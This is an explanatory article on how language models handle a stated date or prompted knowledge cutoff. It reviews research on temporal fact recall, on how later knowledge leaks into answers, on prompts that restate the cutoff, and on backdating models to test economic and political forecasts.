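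The next step is to test the verb tenses. With an open model, a researcher can read the probabilities of the verbs that follow "In 2005 there" and do the same for every year in a range, as van Adrichem and colleagues did. If a provider doesn't give access to probabilities, the researcher can ask the model to complete the sentence fifty times and count the verbs in each tense. The most informative years lie between the stated date and the model's default date, because those are the only years for which the right tense depends on which date the model uses. With a stated date in 2015 and a default of 2024, "In 2019 there" is a good test, but "In 1960 there" is useless because the past tense is right for both dates.

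The final check is to ask questions that don't mention the date but whose answers depend on it. The table gives examples for a model whose default year is 2024 and whose prompt gives the date as 3 March 2015.

| Question | Answer if the model uses the stated date | Answer if it uses its default year |
|---|---|---|
| How many full years ago did the Berlin Wall fall? | 25 | 34 or 35 |
| When is the next leap year? | 2016 | 2024 or 2028 |
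| My passport expires in May 2018. Is it still valid? | Yes | No |
| I was born in 1950. When I turn 67, will that be in the past or the future? | Future | Past |

Repeating the questions with a second stated date, such as one in 2020, shows whether the answers that should change do change. A wrong answer can also come from poor arithmetic, so it helps to see which year the model used in its calculation.

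Questions about the latest holder of a title are a poor test of whether a model has adopted a stated year. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about eighteen recurring events and offices, such as the most recent Winter Olympics, without giving them a date. Before fine-tuning, the models gave a real but outdated answer to 81% of the prompts and a current one to only 4%. A model that names an old champion may have adopted an earlier year, or its answer may just be outdated. A model that names a later champion is leaking later knowledge, but it may still have adopted the stated year. Naming an event instead of a year doesn't work for the tense test either. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", models with training data ending in 2023 still favoured the past tense, although those games took place in 2026.

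For longer texts, the simplest check is to search the output for years later than the stated date and read the verbs around them. If a report supposedly written in 2015 describes events of 2019 in the past tense, the model has not kept to the stated date, even if the date at the top is correct.

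## Getting factual answers as of another date

The British prime minister was David Cameron in 2012 and Theresa May in 2018. If a model's training text covers both years, the text includes both names, and a date in the prompt only has to select the right one. Researchers first used dates this way to get newer answers, because models tended to give old ones. Moving a model back to an earlier date is harder, because it has to ignore things it has learned, including some that affect the answer but don't appear in the question.

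### Moving forward to recent facts

Most training text reaches a model without a date attached. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) explain that if some training sentences place the basketball player LeBron James on the Cavaliers and others place him on the Lakers, with no years to distinguish them, the model can end up with low confidence in both answers.

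To fix this, they put the year in front of each training sentence, as in "year: 2014". They trained T5, an older Google model that fills in gaps in text, on news articles from 2010 to 2018, once with these prefixes and once without. They tested both versions on TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements whose right answer depends on the year. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" should end with Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

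The F1 score for 2010 to 2018 rose from 28.1 to 29.6. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the model's answer shares with the right one. It gives partial credit, so naming one of two racing drivers scores 67. The gain is small, especially since the version without prefixes received no year in the test questions and so couldn't vary its answer by year. The gain also varied with model size, from nothing for the smallest T5 to about two points for the largest.

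The effect is clearer in individual answers than in the average. When asked for Theresa May's position in 2014, the version without prefixes answered prime minister, a post she took later, while the version with prefixes answered home secretary. The prefix could not supply facts from after the training period, and no version correctly predicted a TempLAMA fact that changed after 2018.

Few people can retrain a model with dated text, so Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, looked for ways to get recent answers from an existing model. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, such as "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?" Their main model, Meta's LLaMA2-70B, had training text up to September 2022, but its answers matched 2019 best. They suspect this is because training text contains too little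 about recent facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that OLMo 2's answers were also outdated, and could not recover a clear current year from them.

The table compares several prompts, each starting with five sample questions and answers. It gives each prompt's F1 scores against the correct answers for 2021 and for 2022.

| Method | Score for 2021 | Score for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples whose answers never change, no year | 19.8 | 17.2 |
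| Same samples, with "As of year 2021" | 25.3 | 19.2 |
| Same samples, with "As of year 2022" | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Samples with answers from 2022, no year | 22.8 | 27.6 |
| Samples with answers from 2022, with "As of year 2022" | 23.9 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers from 2022, no year | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Naming 2022 in the prompt raised the score for that year by 7.2 points. Sample answers from 2022 raised it by 10.4 points when the prompt didn't mention the year, and adding the year made no real difference. Fine-tuning scored barely higher than the best prompt.

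These scores look low, but the original model scored 55.9 when an answer that was correct for any year counted. It often gave an answer that was correct for a different year. A date in the prompt can help the model choose the right year, but it can't supply answers the model never learned.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on answers from 2010, which raised its score for that year to 2.8 times the original model's. The model had therefore retained facts from 2010, even though its training text extended twelve years past that date. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning removed the newer facts.

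### How a year selects a fact

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, examined how four open models with seven or eight billion parameters use a year given in the prompt. They used TempLAMA statements in the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and blocked the flow of information from the year to one part of the sentence at a time.

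Blocking the year's influence at the player's name lowered the probability of the right club in the early and middle layers. Blocking it at the last word, where the model produces its answer, lowered the probability from the middle layers onwards. The year therefore affects the answer both by changing how the model represents the player and by directly influencing which club it chooses.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran the same sentence with two different years and copied the activations at the end of the player's name from the first run into the second. The club for the first year became more probable, the club for the second year became less probable, and the probabilities of his other clubs hardly changed. A general signal for the year, calculated from other people's names, produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of what the year changes is specific to the person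 in the question.

This helps to explain why models can fairly easily answer simple factual questions as of another date. Training text contains statements about Ronaldo's club in 2010 and in 2020, and specifying the year makes the model more likely to use one than the other. Niwa and colleagues kept only questions that a model could already answer correctly for at least two years, so their experiment shows how a model selects the right answer when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds. They also put the year in the question itself, and a line such as "Today is 3 March 2010" in a system prompt may work differently.

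Selecting the answer for a given date also requires the model to have learned that answer. A person asked in 2018 when a future event would take place could only give the plan or guess, and text written since then mostly gives the actual date.

### Three kinds of leakage

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether a prompted knowledge cutoff can keep later knowledge out of an answer. Their three sets of questions correspond to three kinds of leakage:

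- *Direct leakage* means that the answer gives the later version of the fact in the question.
- *Semantic leakage* means that the answer uses a word in a sense it acquired later.
- *Causal leakage* means that the answer depends on a later event that the question doesn't mention.

| Kind of leakage | Items | Example | Answer under the cutoff | Leaking answer | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
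| Direct | 675 | Is TikTok accessible in India? (before 2020) | Yes | No | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (around 2010) | The sound of a clock | A video app | 70.0% |
| Causal | 689 | In what year do the Tokyo Olympics take place? (2018) | 2020 | 2021 | 19.2% |

The averages cover three models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o) and two versions of the instruction. The first told the model to use only information that was public before a given year, treat its memory as ending on 31 December of the previous year, and answer without explanation. The second had similar restrictions but allowed the model to reason internally.

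The Tokyo question shows why causal leakage is so much harder to prevent. In 2018, the Games were scheduled for the summer of 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic, which came after the cutoff, led the organisers to postpone them to 2021. Someone answering in 2018 would say 2020, either from the schedule or because the Olympics take place every four years. To give the same answer, a model has to ignore both the postponement and the pandemic that caused it, although the question refers to neither.

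The leak is also hard to detect. The answer "2021" doesn't mention a pandemic, so a search for words such as "COVID" finds nothing. A search for years after 2018 flags both the right answer and the wrong one, and a reader has to know the original schedule to tell them apart.

Some questions have a less certain answer than this one. In one, the model has to predict from 2021 how NVIDIA's share price would develop in 2023, and the expected answer is gradual growth. That may have been the most likely forecast, but a well-informed person could have made a different one. The direct questions also contain mistakes. In one published example, the answer without a cutoff to whether Greenland is part of the European Economic Community is "Yes", although Greenland left in 1985. GPT-4o wrote many of the questions. The researchers reviewed them by hand, but a difference of a few points between two models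 probably still means little.

### How Gao and colleagues scored the answers

The model defines words in free text, so Gao and colleagues needed a way to compare definitions. They used a separate program to turn each definition into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine of two embeddings measures this similarity and is higher for closer meanings.

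Let *old* be the embedding of the word's meaning before the cutoff and *new* the embedding of its later meaning. For any answer *x*, the share of similarity that belongs to the old meaning is

share(*x*) = cos(*x*, *old*) / (cos(*x*, *old*) + cos(*x*, *new*))

The prompt succeeds if

share(answer with the cutoff) > share(answer without the cutoff)

The test counts any movement towards the old meaning as a success, however small. In an invented example, a model defines TikTok as a video app when given no cutoff, and the answer's similarities are 0.20 to the old meaning and 0.80 to the new one, so the old meaning's share is 0.20. When given the cutoff, the model describes the same app in vaguer words, and the similarities become 0.24 and 0.76. The share rises to 0.24, so the formula counts a success, although the answer still describes an app that didn't exist at the cutoff.

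New words cause another problem because they have no old meaning. For "deepfake" with a 2018 cutoff, the expected answer is that the word has no clear definition. The formula therefore measures how similar the model's definition is to that statement, rather than to an actual definition.

For the direct and causal questions, Gao and colleagues gave the model two answer options, one correct without the cutoff and one correct with it. They counted a success whenever the cutoff prompt made the model change its answer.

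A model that chose at random both times would change its answer in half of the cases. The 19.2% for causal questions is far below that, so the models mostly kept the answer they had given without a cutoff. The 82.5% for direct questions is well above half, which is good evidence that the instruction affected the answers.

A model that changes its answer when given a cutoff date may still be using later knowledge. An instruction to ignore everything since 2020 suggests that something has changed since then, and if there are only two possible answers, the model can use its knowledge of the change to reject the current one. Counting only changed answers as successes can also mark a right answer as a failure, as when a model gives 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics both with and without the cutoff.

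### Restating the cutoff before answering

The first instruction in that study allowed only the answer. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does better if it writes one or two short sentences before answering. They kept the instruction and added one or both of two tasks.

In *Self-Recall*, the model writes one sentence giving its cutoff, such as "My knowledge is limited to information publicly available up to December 31, 2004." In *Question-Recall*, it writes one sentence about events or facts relevant to the question, with their years. Self-Recall followed by Question-Recall was usually the best combination. For comparison, the researchers also added the common phrase "Let's think step by step", which makes a model write out its reasoning.

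They used the questions from Gao and colleagues but removed every direct or causal question that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, so that a failure could not simply mean that the model lacked the fact. They also gave the causal questions four answer options and scored them in two ways. The *hard* score counts only the answer that is right under the cutoff, while the *soft* score counts any answer except the one that is right without it.

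| Model and added task | Direct | Word meanings | Causal, hard | Causal, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, none | 68.1% | 68.5% | 39.0% | 51.4% |
| with step-by-step reasoning | 70.8% | 71.8% | 32.6% | 41.6% |
| with Self-Recall | 76.7% | 69.5% | 53.2% | 65.5% |
| with both recall tasks | 80.3% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o, none | 64.7% | 66.8% | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| with step-by-step reasoning | 71.0% | 65.4% | 25.1% | 28.6% |
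| with Self-Recall | 73.5% | 68.5% | 64.6% | 77.2% |
| with both recall tasks | 74.3% | 71.1% | 66.4% | 74.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, none | 80.7% | 66.6% | 61.6% | 68.3% |
| with step-by-step reasoning | 77.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| with Self-Recall | 82.5% | 67.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% |
| with both recall tasks | 78.8% | 68.3% | 70.2% | 81.9% |

The hard score is the better guide because random guessing among four options would score only 25% on it, but 75% on the soft score, which counts any option except the later answer. With Self-Recall, GPT-4o's soft score of 77.2% is only just above chance, while its hard score of 64.6% is far above it. The 12.6-point gap comes from questions where the model avoided the later answer but chose another wrong one.

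Using both recall tasks together raised all three models' hard scores by between 9 and 20 points. A single sentence stating the cutoff accounted for most of the gain. The effect on word meanings was much smaller, and gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse on direct questions with both tasks than with neither.

Asai and colleagues suggest that a model keeps to a limit better after stating it itself. A simpler possibility is that the added sentence puts the cutoff right next to the answer, where it may have more influence than an earlier instruction. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

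### A benchmark on which every right answer is "No"

Each question from Gao and colleagues has a single cutoff. To test whether the gap between the cutoff and the event matters, Asai and colleagues took 900 wars, battles and other events from Wikidata, 100 from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They kept only events that the model could date correctly without a cutoff. For each one, they asked "Has a historical event called [event] ever occurred?" with ten cutoffs, from the year of the event to nine years earlier.

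With the basic instruction, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in 72.0% of cases on average. Self-Recall raised this to 81.6% and both recall tasks together to 89.5%.

The right answer is "No" under all ten cutoffs, so a model that answered "No" to everything would score 100%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a stronger tendency to say "No" after a sentence about the limits of one's knowledge. Repeating the questions with a cutoff some years after the event, when the right answer is "Yes", would test for this tendency. The appendix defines "Yes" as correct in that case, but the paper reports no results for it. Checking that the model can date each event doesn't test for this tendency, because that check uses no cutoff and doesn't ask for a yes or no.

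The results for individual cutoffs also leave it unclear whether the model followed the cutoff well or just became more likely to answer "No". With both recall tasks, success stayed between 88.9% and 91.0% at every distance between the cutoff and the event, which is consistent with either explanation. With the basic instruction, success fell from 74.9% when the cutoff was nine years before the event to 67.3% when it was in the same year, so the date had some influence there.

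The other questions are better evidence. Some direct questions, such as one about TikTok in India, have "Yes" as the right answer under the cutoff, and Llama-3.3-70B still gained 12 points on the direct set. The causal questions have four options, few of which amount to a plain "No", and the hard score rose by nearly 20 points. So the recall tasks probably help, though 89.5% may overstate how well they work.

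### Two apparent conflicts

Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on causal questions. With the first instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 72.3% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 47.8%, compared with 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.4% for GPT-4o. But in Asai and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's hard score.

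Gao and colleagues compared models with different training, while Asai and colleagues added one phrase to the prompt of the same model. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B have no special training in long reasoning, and what they write first tends to determine what follows. In one published example, the question is when YouTube's Partner Program launched, and the cutoff is 2005. Answering step by step, the model first writes that YouTube was founded in 2005 and the program launched in 2007, then chooses 2007. A reasoning model may start the same way, but it has learned to check its steps and discard some of them.

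The results for gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, fit this account. It had the highest causal score of the three models with the basic instruction, and the added phrase changed its hard score by only 0.4 points. The explanation is still a guess, because neither paper compares the same model with and without reasoning. Gao and colleagues also counted changed answers without reporting whether the reasoning contained later facts, so DeepSeek-R1 may sometimes have recalled the postponed date in its reasoning but left it out of its answer.

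Step-by-step reasoning helps on some questions and hurts on others. It raised success on the 900 historical events from 72.0% to 82.2%, and it helped GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B on direct questions. For these, the model can recall the date of an event and compare it with the cutoff before answering. On a causal question, recalling what happened puts the wrong answer into the text, and there may be no obvious date to compare.

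The other conflict is over GPT-4o's results on causal questions. Gao and colleagues report 14.4%, while Asai and colleagues, using the same instruction, report 50.5% on the hard score and 56.7% on the soft one. The looser soft score can explain only about six points of this difference, so most of it must come from the choice of questions and their format.

Gao and colleagues recorded a failure when GPT-4o already gave the older answer without a cutoff and kept it when given one. Asai and colleagues removed such questions, which raises the success rate. But filtering alone would explain the difference between 14.4% and 50.5% only if it left fewer than 200 of the 689 questions, since 14.4% of 689 is about 99 successes, and 99 is 50.5% of about 196. Asai and colleagues don't report how many questions remained. Having four options instead of two probably also contributed, and OpenAI may have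 updated GPT-4o between the two studies.

For direct questions the difference is reversed, with GPT-4o's success rate at 85.5% in the earlier paper and 64.7% in the later one. Neither paper's figures can therefore be treated as the general success rate of a prompted cutoff. Comparisons between prompts within one paper are safer because the questions and scoring are the same.

### Wording the prompt

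A user who wants a recorded fact should put the year in the question, as in "Who was the British prime minister in March 2012?" Training text states the answer directly, and the model doesn't have to ignore anything. A prompted cutoff is useful when the answer has to reflect what people knew or expected at the time, or when the user can't rewrite every question.

The cutoff should be a full date. "A 2018 cutoff" could mean that 2018 is the last year the model may use or the first year it may not, and the two readings can lead to opposite answers about an event in mid-2018. Both papers used an instruction in which a 2018 cutoff means that the model's memory ends on 31 December 2017.

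The prompt should also include instructions for when the answer wasn't yet known. The YouTube question offers three years and "Never launched" as options, and "Never launched" counts as correct under the cutoff. But someone in 2004 would not have heard of YouTube and could not have known that a program would never launch. An open question that allows the answer "not known" is more accurate. A user who wants a prediction should ask for the plan or the most likely outcome as of that date.

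Asking for an explanation involves a trade-off. The basic instruction forbids one, which keeps answers short but hides any later knowledge behind them. A free explanation exposes leaks, but with models such as GPT-4o it may also cause them. One sentence stating the cutoff and another giving dated facts are a reasonable compromise on the present evidence, since they helped with causal questions and leave something to inspect. A prompt on these lines might read:

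> Use only information that was public on 31 December 2017. First state this limit in one sentence. Then give one sentence of relevant facts with their years, none later than 2017. Then answer the question. If the question concerns a later event, give the outcome people expected as of that date, or write "not known" if there was no clear expectation.

The first three steps follow Asai and colleagues. The final instruction is an addition that neither paper tested, so it needs checking on questions with known answers.

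Sample questions with answers from the target year can also help. Zhao and colleagues found that they did, but tested only LLaMA2 and recent years, so the benefit may be smaller for newer models or older dates. The user has to check the samples, because an answer from the wrong year would make the model more likely to answer as of that year.

Web search is risky even with a date filter. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) found that filtered search brought later information into models' explanations, partly because people edit web pages after the date shown on them. Even for questions about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, leaked claims accounted for 17% to 19% of the influence on their predictions.

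### Signs of leakage

Some leaks appear in answers that are otherwise right. One model was asked, with a cutoff at the end of 2020, whether El Salvador has adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. It wrote that the country's legislature had voted to do so on 9 June 2021, then stated that it had no information about events after 2020 and answered "No". The answer is correct under the cutoff and counts as a success, even though the explanation mentions the 2021 vote.

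Denials can also leak later knowledge. For the YouTube question, one answer under the 2005 cutoff stated that YouTube had not introduced a Partner Program as of 2004, but YouTube itself didn't exist yet. Mentioning a person, company or product before its time is a leak even when the statement about it is true.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) includes instructions for an automatic checker that also cover a less obvious case, in which an earlier secret is disclosed after the cutoff. If a government revealed in 2020 that it had held secret talks in 2015, an answer with a 2017 cutoff should not mention them, because the relevant date is when a fact became public. A search for years after 2017 would miss this mistake, since the talks took place before the cutoff.

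Zhang and colleagues use the same principle to check explanations one claim at a time. They split an explanation into single statements, find the earliest date on which each could have been public, and mark those later than the cutoff. Because some leaked statements matter more than others, they also estimate how much each one influences the prediction. They do this by giving the model different subsets of the statements and measuring how the prediction changes when one is added. The result is called a Shapley value, φ, and the final score is

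leakage = (sum of |φ| over leaked statements) / (sum of |φ| over all statements)

If three statements have values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is from after the cutoff, the leakage is 0.3 / 1.0, or 30%.

With only a date in the prompt, leakage about events the models could have learned about in training was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. When the models also reviewed their own answers, leakage fell to 1.6%, 1.7% and 0.8%. These figures cover only what a model writes down. If knowing an outcome makes a model more confident in a prediction that it then justifies with older facts, the check would not catch it. This matters most in forecasting, where *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that cutoff instructions closed only about half of the gap between pretended and real ignorance.

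Causal leakage is easiest to find by comparing answers across cutoffs. For example, a user can ask what year the Tokyo Olympics take place, with cutoffs at the end of 2017, 2018 and 2020. The first two answers should be 2020 and the last should be 2021. If all three are 2021, the cutoff has had no effect. If all three are 2020, the model may be avoiding the later answer whatever the date, a bias that the 900-event benchmark does not check for.

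Questions with surprising outcomes are also better for detecting whether a model is using knowledge from after the cutoff. If a model answering as of 2018 says the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2021, it is almost certainly using later knowledge, because the Games were then planned for 2020. A correct answer about the 2024 Paris Olympics is weaker evidence, since the model may be relying on plans already published by 2018.

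## Backdating a model to test its forecasts

A researcher can test how well a language model predicts elections by *backdating* it, which means telling it that today is an earlier date, such as 1 March 2015, and then asking what will happen in 2016. The researcher can score the answer immediately, whereas waiting for the result of the next election can take years, and by then the model may be obsolete. In finance, a test of this kind on past data is called a *backtest*.

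*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) cites three papers on economic forecasting that rely on telling the model to use no data from after the forecast date. One of them is about inflation forecasts at the Czech National Bank. Such a test is valid only if the model forecasts 2016 as it would forecast a year missing from its training data. The results for causal leakage give reason to doubt this, because later knowledge often affected answers without appearing in them.

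### How remembered outcomes improve a score

*Lookahead bias* is the distortion of a test result that occurs when a forecast uses information from after the forecast date. It also occurs without language models. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading programs built on language models, gives the example of a moving average centred on the day in question, which includes later prices. The standard protection is to train on earlier data and test on later data. This doesn't work with a language model because the developer has already trained it on text from both periods.

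Forecasting researchers usually score probabilities with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table shows a hypothetical model that has memorized the outcomes of A and C but not of B and D.

| Event | Outcome | Forecast without memory | Squared error | Forecast with memory | Squared error |
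|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| B | 0 | 30% | 0.09 | 30% | 0.09 |
| C | 1 | 30% | 0.49 | 90% | 0.01 |
| D | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.195 | | 0.036 |

Three quarters of the improvement comes from C, which the model would otherwise have considered unlikely. Even a vague memory that raised the forecast for C from 30% to 50%, and changed nothing else, would lower the average score to 0.135. The model would then rank ahead of a better forecaster that scored 0.15 without any memory of the outcomes.

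### Pretended and real ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tests directly whether an instruction can prevent this. The researchers took yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and gave them to nine models with knowledge cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025. They used two groups of questions:

- 201 questions were resolved before the earliest cutoff, so every model could have learned the outcome in training.
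- 276 questions were resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have.

These add up to 477, the total in the paper's abstract, although its methods section gives 470. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, ran every question three times and averaged the forecasts. If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both groups. The measure is therefore

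gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions

The instruction closed 48% of the gap. The remaining gap was 0.086 for the three models that the paper classes as reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six, an average of about 0.07. Another table lists average scores of 0.11 and 0.24 as results with the instruction, but they probably come from the runs without it, since closing 48% of that 0.13 gap would also leave about 0.07.

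The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that heavy press coverage makes outcomes such as election results harder to suppress. If so, backdating is least reliable for the events people most often want to forecast.

### Whether the later questions were harder

A gap could also arise if the later questions were harder. The researchers checked this with forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The users scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011, compared with about 0.07 for the models.

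Even after this check, part of the remaining gap could come from the fixed date. The users had current news for both groups, but a model that really answered as of January 2023 would have to forecast at most about fifteen months ahead for the earlier group and at least two years ahead for the later one, and longer forecasts are usually harder.

Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. Questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024 fall after GPT-5.1's September 2024 cutoff but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which the paper gives as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored better on these questions, with 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On questions whose outcomes neither model could know, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against 0.23. Each model's score also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1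 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Harder questions would have affected both models at the same time, so I think this is the paper's best evidence that remembered outcomes improve backdated scores.

### Reasoning models and clean explanations

With the cutoff instruction in place, asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly widened the gap, from 0.086 to 0.097 for the reasoning models and from 0.064 to 0.067 for the others.

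The larger gap for reasoning models is somewhat uncertain, because the group has only three models and the comparison group includes two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI also trained to reason. The gap can be consistent with the finding by Gao and colleagues that DeepSeek-R1 handled causal questions much better than ordinary models. They counted changed answers, while the Brier score also reflects small shifts in probability. A reasoning model could therefore avoid the later answer more often and still give probabilities skewed towards what happened.

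The written reasoning rarely reveals this. Half of the gap remained, yet GPT-4o found no reference to later information in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the other models'. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36.

Some leaks are obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. Those votes, which cleared the way for Finland, took place in March 2023, after the date in the instruction. In other cases, the text doesn't show whether the model used later information. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the probability of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, starting from a historical rate of 10–20% and ending at 4%. It may have used its knowledge of the outcome, but a careful forecaster could also have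 chosen 4%.

Backdating can even lead a researcher to choose the wrong prompt. Without a cutoff instruction, step-by-step reasoning worsened scores on the earlier questions but improved them on the later ones. A researcher who tested only on past events would have rejected the prompt that worked better on unknown outcomes.

### Changing the date but keeping the figures

The Metaculus study requires questions from before and after the cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia developed a test that needs only past data. They give a model the same economic figures twice, once with a real date and once with a false one, and check whether the forecasts differ.

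The table shows the two prompts from their first test for November 2008. The interest rate is the lower end of the range set by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Inflation is growth in the consumer price index (CPI), and GDP growth is adjusted for inflation.

| Part of the prompt | Real date | False date |
|---|---|---|
| Use no knowledge from after | 15 November 2005 | 15 November 2005 |
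| Today's date | 15 November 2008 | 15 February 2030 |
| Interest rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Latest GDP growth | 0.8% (third quarter of 2008) | 0.8% (fourth quarter of 2029) |
| Latest inflation | 3.7% (October 2008) | 3.7% (January 2030) |
| Forecast the interest rate on | 15 November 2009 | 15 February 2031 |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set the cutoff three years before the real date, so that the model has to rely on the figures and on general economic knowledge.
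2. Collect 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the false one.
3. Compare the two distributions.
4. Repeat this for every quarter from May 2005 to February 2025, which gives 80 dates, and separately for the interest rate, inflation and GDP growth.

If a model follows the cutoff, there is no obvious reason for it to treat the same figures differently in 2008 and 2030. The model passes if the two distributions match on all 80 dates, apart from differences that could be due to chance.

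The researchers compare the distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the shares of real-date and false-date forecasts at or below any given value. For example, if 90% of the real-date forecasts and 20% of the false-date forecasts are at or below 0.5%, the gap at that value is 0.70. They then shuffle the date labels 10,000 times to see how often chance alone gives a distance at least as large as the one they observed. Because they test 80 dates, they apply a *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies each p-value by 80.

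Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, three leading open models of 2025, all failed on all three variables. The highest corrected p-value was 0.008, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can produce. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Published sample responses for two dates show the size of the effect.

| Model | Interest rate, real date (November 2008) | Same figures, dated 2030 | GDP growth, real date (May 2021) | Same figures, dated 2030 |
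|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 Instruct | 0.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | −0.8% |

With the 2008 date, the models mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession and forecast further rate cuts. With the 2030 date, they treated inflation of 3.7% as the main problem and forecast rate increases. The Federal Reserve actually cut the rate to zero in December 2008 and kept it there throughout 2009. The real date also produced lower inflation and GDP forecasts for November 2008. For May 2021, the real date produced higher growth forecasts because the models identified a recovery from the pandemic.

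DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often showed no sign of knowledge about later events. Its argument for a rate cut in 2008 seemed to follow from the figures alone, but it argued for an increase when the same figures were dated 2030.

### What failing and passing mean

Failing this first test shows that the date itself affects the forecast, but not that the model used knowledge of the outcome. Anyone making a forecast in November 2008 knew about the financial crisis. This knowledge is off limits in the test, which has a 2005 cutoff, but allowed in an ordinary backtest. A model could fail by using facts from 2008 without using anything from 2009. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the responses for November 2008 and May 2021 and found almost no direct references to events after the forecast date, but they note that a model can use such information without mentioning it.

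Their second test moves the cutoff to the forecast date, as in an ordinary backtest. All three models failed again, but even a model that followed the instruction perfectly could fail this test. Given the real date, it may use what people knew about the crisis in November 2008, but it has no such background for 2030. The test is meant to detect *context bias* as well as lookahead bias. Context bias arises because a model has rich background knowledge about past periods that it will lack when forecasting after its training ends, so it may be less accurate then than it was in backtests.

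A few responses to the second test did show lookahead bias. Qwen3's explanation for a forecast dated 15 August 2008 mentioned the sharp fall in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

A model may also react to the year or month itself. To check for this, the researchers set the cutoff to August 2025 and varied the stated date up to November 2035. Changing one future date to another usually affected the forecasts much less than changing the real date to a false one. However, Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, and for figures from February 2025, the two kinds of change had about the same effect. The test should therefore include this check.

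Passing would not prove that a model is free of lookahead bias, for several reasons:

- The model might use later information equally under both dates.
- It might recognise the figures. If it links a rate of 1.0%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7% to late 2008, a false date hides little.
- The figures might lead to the same forecast anyway. In the second test, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 gave indistinguishable interest rate forecasts on all four dates in 2009. With rates at zero and the economy shrinking, zero was the obvious forecast under either date.

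### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is to remove details that could help a model recall an outcome. Researchers in finance often do this with company names. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) proposed removing names and other identifying details from news before asking GPT-3.5 whether the news was good or bad for the share price.

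The paper found that the model's knowledge of the companies interfered with its reading of the news, and that this *distraction effect* outweighed any advantage from remembered outcomes. Lookahead bias alone should have made the backtest results worse when the names were hidden. The difference between masked and unmasked results combines both effects, which can offset each other, so a small difference doesn't rule out lookahead bias. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones may be better at using what they remember.

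Masking can remove useful information too. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of an announcement that could signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but disciplined cost management at a profitable technology company. Some researchers replace only names and ticker symbols with placeholders such as "FIRM_1". Others also have a model paraphrase the whole text, which hides more clues but can remove more of the context needed to interpret the news.

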